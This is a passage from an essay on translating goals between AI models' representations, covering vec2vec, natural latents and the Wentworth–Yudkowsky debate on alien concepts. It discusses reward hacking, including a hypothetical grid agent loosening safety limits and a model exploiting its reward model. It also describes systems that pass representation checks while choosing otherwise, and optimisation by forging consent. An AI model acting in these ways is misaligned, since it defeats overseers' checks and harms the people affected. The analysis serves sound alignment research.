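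Training can also change the representations themselves. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that a language model's hidden states for the same text differed significantly between stages of its training. A map fitted at the start could become inaccurate even for ordinary inputs, and engineers would have to refit it as the system learns. In a related result, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward function that worked for the agent trained alongside it could fail when reused to train a new agent.

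### Representing a value without pursuing it

Matching two representation spaces does not make a model act on a translated goal, because the model can represent a value accurately while its choices depend on something else.

Suppose a planner represents each treatment by its health gain, its cost and the patient's consent, and always chooses the treatment with the largest health gain. A perfect map would find the direction for consent, and a probe would read it correctly for every treatment. But the planner would still choose treatments that patients had refused. Its representations would have the same geometry whether or not consent affected its choices.

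A system might even need an accurate representation of a safeguard to get around it. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages a power grid and earns reward for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. To do this, it has to know that the limits cause shutdowns.

There is little direct evidence on how often trained models behave like this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that a language model's hidden states differed between normal responses and responses that exploited the reward model, which hints that the model represented the difference while it went on exploiting the reward. But the comparison covered only sixteen responses, and the hidden states may have reflected the responses' wording rather than their quality.

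To find out whether a model acts on a value, engineers have to change its representation of that value and see whether its choices change. In a version of this test, Lee and colleagues added transferred corrigibility vectors to models, and the models' answers changed. This shows that the vectors can influence behaviour when added, but not that the models pursue corrigibility without the intervention. Using the translated goal as a reward may not ensure that a system pursues it either, since the system can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied high reward during training.

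### How much error each use tolerates

For each of the three uses of a translated goal, the table compares two maps with the same average error. The probe figures assume Gaussian data.

| | Extra rotation of 11.5° | u reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the map | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reward: true value of the chosen outcome | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| Probe: ordinary outcomes on the wrong side of the average | 2.4% | 8.5% |
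| Steering: change in true score from a push of length 0.1 | 0.098 | −0.028 |

A reward tolerates the least error, since one large mistake can decide which outcome the system chooses.

A probe tolerates more translation error than a goal does, provided that it monitors outcomes like those in the data. Even with u reversed, it classifies more than nine in ten of them correctly. But a probe for u alone would be wrong every time, which matters because overseers often want warnings about rare things.

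Steering can still work with a large error in angle. The change in the true score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the correct and translated vectors, so an error of 60 degrees still gives half the intended effect. An error of more than 90 degrees pushes the system the wrong way, as reversing u does here, but the engineer can stop when behaviour gets worse. Real networks are not linear, so a strong push may have other effects.

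### Detecting a bad translation

Held-out pairs are known pairs that were not used to fit the map. Measuring the map's error on them separately in each direction would easily reveal the reversal of u, which a single overall score would hide. Along u, the mean squared error is four times the variance, whereas guessing the average would give an error equal to the variance.

Random pairs are less useful when the important cases are rare. If a concept appears in one input in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance of missing it, and it takes about 3,000 pairs to reduce that chance to 5%. It would be better to choose pairs that involve the concepts the goal depends on. Pairs from a familiar collection can also give false confidence, as vec2vec's drop in accuracy on medical records shows. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) recommends a broader test for AI alignment that holds out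 whole proxies, each with its own data and standard of success, as well as examples within each proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers distinguish a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test from the performance of a system trained on it. Besides a fixed test, a translated goal needs a test on outcomes that the optimising system itself selects. In the rare-direction example, the translated goal scores the chosen outcome 1, while the original goal in the source model scores it −0.28, so comparing the two scores would reveal the problem. But this works only if the source model can process the outcome and still represents it correctly so far from ordinary data.

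Engineers can check whether independently fitted maps agree without using any pairs. If one map reverses u and another does not, their translated goals will give the chosen outcome very different values. Engineers could also average the two translated goals, which gives (0.6, 0). A system that maximises this average chooses (1, 0), which has a true value of 0.6. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which combining several reward models, or scoring outcomes pessimistically, reduced the harm from over-optimisation.

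But agreement between maps from repeated fits doesn't rule out an error they all share. Exact symmetries might cause visible disagreement, because repeated fits could produce different maps. If a wrong map fits better than the right one, however, every fit may produce the wrong one.

A system that abstains does nothing when the maps disagree or an outcome lies too far from the data. In the example, abstaining gives 0 instead of −0.28. It is hard to know when to stop abstaining. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an incomplete proxy could lead a system to do anything to the neglected quantities, the safest policy is to switch the system off immediately, which gains nothing. They get a better result by assuming that the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly and receives frequent updates to its proxy. Abstention is therefore most useful as a pause in which people check the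 proposed outcome and correct the goal. Doing nothing can also be harmful, as it would be for a patient who needs treatment.

A system that represents the goal correctly but does not act on it could pass both the held-out pairs test and the test of agreement between maps, because both compare representations or scores. Detecting such a system requires testing what it chooses.

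## Do the concepts in which human goals are stated converge?

Checking a translated goal only makes sense if the second model has counterparts for the concepts the goal depends on. If the model has nothing that corresponds to consent, no map can carry a goal about consent into it. Researchers disagree about how likely systems more capable than people are to lack such counterparts.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

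The usual version of the optimistic view comes from *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. According to the hypothesis, most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it, so a short summary is enough to predict its effects there. A car contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone waiting to cross the road needs to know only its size, position and speed. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are also the concepts people ordinarily use, and many other kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same ones.

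If the hypothesis is right, a capable AI system will have a concept of a car because anything that predicts traffic well needs one. Wentworth hoped to test it with an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in an environment and output them in a standard format.

Someone could accept the hypothesis for the things people care about, such as trees and other people, but doubt it for human values. A system could have an excellent concept of a person without having any concept of treating a person fairly.

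### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another agent's model. They treat concepts as latent variables, which a model uses to explain its observations without observing them directly. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

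- **Mediation.** For someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either set of observations is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in a distant chunk.

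For an exact example, suppose a patient visits a clinic twice, on unrelated days, and each record gives the patient's blood type and the day of the week. Blood type is a natural latent because it appears in each record and the records have nothing else in common. Suppose Alice uses this latent, while Bob uses a clumsier one, "blood type and day of the first visit". Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, but it can't be determined from the second record. Alice's concept is still easy to find in Bob's model by ignoring the day, but Bob's concept has no counterpart in Alice's model.

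Wentworth and Lorell prove that whenever Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Alice's is a function of Bob's. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and two independent quantities can only always be equal if neither varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's.

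No other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of whichever he chooses only if X₁ and X₂ each reveal it on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that tolerates small errors. They illustrate it with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. The batches are independent given the bias, and they nearly always have the same majority side, so the bias should almost determine that side. If all biases are equally likely, seeing one batch leaves an average of about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss.

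### What the theorem assumes

The theorem doesn't show that natural latents exist in any particular case, and often they don't. It also assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations in the same way. Suppose two patients attend the clinic together on the same two days, giving four records. If Alice groups the records by day, each group shows both patients' blood types, and the two blood types are her natural latent. If Bob groups them by patient, each group shows both days, and the two days are his natural latent. Alice and Bob have the same data, but neither's natural latent is a function of the other's.

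A system whose sensors or purposes lead it to divide the world differently could therefore have different natural concepts. An observer on the scale of single molecules might have no use for temperature.

The redundancy condition is hard for value terms to meet. A signed form and the patient's own account may both show whether the patient consented to an operation, but a video of the operation probably won't, so consent is natural with respect to some pairs of observations and not others.

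This theorem also does not show that structure-only alignment would work. Alice and Bob know that they have the same X₁ and X₂, which amounts to having paired data. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but a procedure that uses only their two sets of latents might be unable to find it.

As evidence that concepts converge, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples. A child who hears "dog" a few times could take it to mean dogs, brown things, or animals seen in the morning, so the child must have ruled out most candidate meanings before hearing the word. This is good evidence about people but weaker evidence about other minds, since children have similar brains and grow up among similar things.

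### The case for alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects much less agreement. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, quotes him as saying that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that this explains most of their disagreement about AI.

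Wentworth then argues that if the hypothesis failed badly, people could not give a system human values or even rely on it to follow instructions, because the words in an instruction would have no exact counterpart in its model. A system with the goal of keeping humans around would apply its own concept of "human", and might replace us with something that fitted that concept but took fewer resources. Any translation between our concepts and the system's would fail once the system optimised hard enough to reach cases where they differed. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is right on this point at about 10–20%.

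This is Wentworth's reconstruction, which he warns is in his own terms. Yudkowsky's reply beneath the post is more moderate than the statement Wentworth quotes. He expects "some noticeable alignments to human ontology" in concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons. He expects less agreement about actions and what they make possible, and the least about concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals, such as "easy to understand". A system that never experiences effort may lack that category and instead sort problems by which of several methods work on them.

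Yudkowsky puts both human values and corrigibility in this last group. If he is right, agreement about animals and vehicles is little evidence of agreement about the concepts needed to state human goals. One participant in the discussion argued that human values are heavily reflective because people care about their own feelings, such as joy and pain, and want some control over their own futures. A robot that only wants to minimise the amount of blue in the universe has no such concerns.

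Lucius Bushnaq objected that a system which predicts people will need a model of their values, including the values they profess but fail to live up to. He compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a mathematics test, which is easier if you know the correct answers. The objection seems strong for any system that deals with people. But another participant answered that what people do and what they say they want may both fail to extend coherently to circumstances far from our own, and that a system can model both perfectly without settling what we would want there.

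Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, asked how much difference between concepts is too much, given that two people's concepts also differ. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure this. The earlier results on optimisation suggest that the answer depends on how powerful the system is, because a small difference between concepts matters more when a system searches for extreme cases.

Neither man expects current training methods to aim a system reliably at a chosen concept, even if the system has that concept.

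### How alignment researchers read vec2vec

When Jha and colleagues published vec2vec in 2025, participants in online AI alignment forums asked whether it was evidence against models having alien concepts. Some thought the method could be very useful if it also worked on the activations inside language models, because researchers who identified a concept in one model could then look for it in others. Shared structure might then also explain why the same tricks for getting past safety training work on several models. Others noted that the experiments covered embeddings of whole texts, which may not resemble the representations a model reasons with.

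When a reader asked Wentworth whether the vec2vec result supported his hypothesis, he answered that it was probably irrelevant. He assumes by default that experimental machine learning papers don't measure what their authors think they measure. This is a general rule of thumb, and he named no particular flaw in vec2vec.

Another sceptic did suggest a test. A text's embedding may record superficial facts, such as how often certain words occur in it, and a translator could match texts by those facts without matching their meanings. The sceptic proposed training models on different languages and checking whether metaphorical sentences still match, or training them on two mathematical formulations of quantum mechanics and checking whether they identify equivalent theorems.

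Later experiments answer part of this. Dar's near-rotation and the independent tests by Schnaus and colleagues leave little doubt that the spaces of text models match. Yin and colleagues' map between English and Chinese is harder to explain by word counts, since the two languages share almost no words. But the English and Chinese texts in that study came from the same talks, given by people to human audiences. The map is therefore good evidence that languages share meanings, but it has little bearing on whether a mind that learned differently would share them.

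### Structure that comes from human data

Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained models share structure, and ask what it is a structure of. They distinguish this claim from four others: that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it reflects the fundamental nature of reality. They reject the last, which they attribute to Huh and colleagues, and take no position on the other three.

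Dragons are one of their counterexamples. In English and Portuguese text, the word for "dragon" lies near the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. All three share the same structure, but there are no dragons for it to reflect. They also mention words such as "good" and "ought", which many philosophers think don't describe the world.

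Their own explanation is causal. People experience mountains and trails together, so they write about and photograph them together. Text models and image models then both learn this pattern of human experience. Human needs also shape the recordings. Ordinary cameras capture light with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres because human eyes do, and common audio formats take 44,100 samples a second to cover the range of human hearing.

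This explanation is partly good news for anyone who wants AI systems to share our concept of honesty, because a model can learn the concept from human text whether or not honesty is part of the structure of nature. But the agreement then depends on how people train models, and a system that learns mainly from simulations or its own experiments might not share the concept. The limits that Huh and colleagues concede, such as differences in data, narrow tasks and developers' habit of modeling AI on people, also suggest that agreement depends on training choices.

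Physics gives some reason to doubt that more varied training data would make concepts converge. A defender of convergence can argue that a system trained on photographs, satellite images, protein structures and particle collisions would have to find concepts that serve for all of them, and perhaps it would. But physicists describe light as rays when they design a camera and as waves when they explain the colours of a soap film, and they keep both descriptions because each works at its own scale. A system with data from every scale might likewise end up with several sets of concepts, only some of them like ours.

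### Newman's objection

Even a perfect match between two models would not show what their common structure represents. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know the structure of the physical world but not the nature of the things that have it. Newman replied that knowing only the structure would tell us almost nothing about the world, because any collection with enough members has that structure under some relation.

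Take three medical outcomes: a cure, no change and an injury. The relation "better than" puts them in a chain, with the cure first and the injury last. Suppose we know only that a model contains three items and a relation that puts them in a chain. Three items have six possible orders:

| Order | A relation that produces it |
|---|---|
| Cure, no change, injury | better than |
| Injury, no change, cure | worse than |
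| Injury, cure, no change | more expensive than |
| Cure, injury, no change | earlier in the alphabet than |
| No change, injury, cure | later in the alphabet than |
| No change, cure, injury | cheaper than |

All six have the same structure. The items need not be medical outcomes, since three teaspoons can also form a chain. Anyone who claims that some relation puts three things in a chain therefore claims only that there are at least three things. Russell accepted the objection.

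Newman's argument does not make it trivial to match two models. The relation in each model is already fixed, because researchers compute it from the vectors and may not redefine cosine similarity to make the spaces fit, so vec2vec could have failed. The objection applies when somebody concludes from the match that both models represent the world correctly, because "correctly" has no meaning until we say which things and relations in the world count.

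### What ties a representation to its object

The usual reply to Newman's objection is that a representation's causes and uses rule out most alternative interpretations. For example, the vector that stands for a cure can be traced to actual cures that people witnessed and wrote about, but not to teaspoons.

Causes alone don't settle what a state represents, because they leave open the disjunction problem that *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses. If a horse in poor light causes the same state in an observer as a dog does, a theory has to explain why the state represents dogs, and is mistaken about the horse, rather than representing dogs or horses. The philosopher Ruth Millikan and others appeal to function, and say that the state represents what it evolved to indicate. Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp, is a difficult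 case for this theory. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on this view his thoughts are about nothing, even though he behaves just as the person would.

AI models did not evolve biologically either, so the paper favours the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that learning can supply the necessary history. On this view, a state comes to represent something when it plays a stable part in the system's successes, and what it represents also depends on how later parts of the system use it. To find out what a model represents, researchers would have to study what its internal states do in particular tasks, as well as how they are arranged.

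This view raises a problem for goals. A language model is trained to predict text, so it learned its representation of consent because that helped it predict what people write about consent. Medical records of consent are usually accurate, so recorded and actual consent hardly differ in training. If the representation's function is to track recorded consent, a system that optimises it could do as well by forging a signature as by getting the patient's agreement. A second model trained on the same kind of text would probably share the ambiguity.

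### Concepts with no human counterpart

A more capable system may also have concepts that people lack. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* treats translation into such a system as the harder part of the problem and suggests that the gap could resemble the one between a person and a rat. Rats have a brain region that recognises objects, but presumably nothing corresponding to a creation myth. The post challenges anyone who thinks translation must always be possible to explain how it would work for the rat.

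The rat example is less discouraging when we translate goals from the poorer model to the richer one, which is the direction we need. A rat's goal of finding food is easy to state in human terms. Similarly, with natural latents, Alice's concept is a function of Bob's even when Bob's contains more. If a more capable system only refines our concepts, de Blanc's method for translating goals applies.

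Refining a concept can still leave a goal undecided. For most of history, a person whose breathing and heartbeat had stopped for good was dead, and nobody needed a finer concept. Mechanical ventilators then allowed a heart to keep beating in a patient whose brain had irreversibly stopped working. The goal of keeping patients alive did not determine what to do in these cases, and studying the old concept could not have settled the question, so doctors and lawmakers had to decide. A system with much finer concepts than ours could face many such choices. Giving all the new cases the same value when translating a goal into those concepts is also a choice, but one made without anyone noticing.

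The problem is worse if the system's concepts overlap ours without matching them. Wentworth suggests that a faithful translation of a human concept might then be extremely long, so people would need great precision to specify it. People using a matching procedure would get no warning, because it returns the nearest available vector whether or not a true counterpart exists.

One participant in the vec2vec debate suggested detecting missing concepts by translating a vector into the other model and back and checking what is lost. In the earlier example of a small model with no coordinate for consent, a treatment at (2, 1, −3) in the large model goes to (2, 1) and comes back as (2, 1, 0), and the error of 3 shows that the small model lacks something. This should work for simple linear maps. It is less reliable for a flexible translator like vec2vec, because cycle-consistency training rewards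 it for returning vectors unchanged, and it may learn to hide the extra information somewhere in the translated vector.

*Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* also proposes training the more capable model so that its concepts lie where people expect to find them, while leaving room for other concepts. This might well be safer than searching for a correspondence after training, but it would not be structure-only alignment, because people would supply the correspondence during training.

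### Evidence that would favour each side

The existing experiments barely test the dispute, because nearly all the models learned from human text and images or from tasks that people designed. More informative tests would change what the models learn from, or separately examine the concepts used to state human goals. Ramidi and Scharp propose the first two tests in the table, the third follows from Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth, and *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* proposes the fourth.

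| Test | Result that favours shared concepts | Result that favours alien concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Train separate models on images, sounds and text from a simulated world whose underlying factors are known | All the models recover those factors | The models predict well but use different factors |
| Compare human-centred models with recordings from animals' brains | The two match closely | The match fails outside a few basic categories |
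| Measure translation separately for objects, actions and values | Values translate about as well as objects | Accuracy falls from objects to actions to values |
| Train one agent on a game and another on a version with new possibilities, then translate the first agent's goals | The second agent pursues what the first one wanted | The second agent satisfies the translated goal in ways the first would have rejected |

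The third test could begin with existing models. Lee and colleagues transferred corrigibility vectors between models of the same family, so their result is limited evidence that values translate well. The same experiment on a system that had learned mostly without human text would be far more informative.

Each of these tests should also include a map fitted to known pairs. If matching without pairs fails but the fitted map works on new examples, the second model has the concept and the matching missed it, as seems to have happened with molecules in Yin and colleagues' experiments. If a map fitted to plenty of pairs also fails on new examples, the second model may lack the concept, although a more flexible map might still find it.
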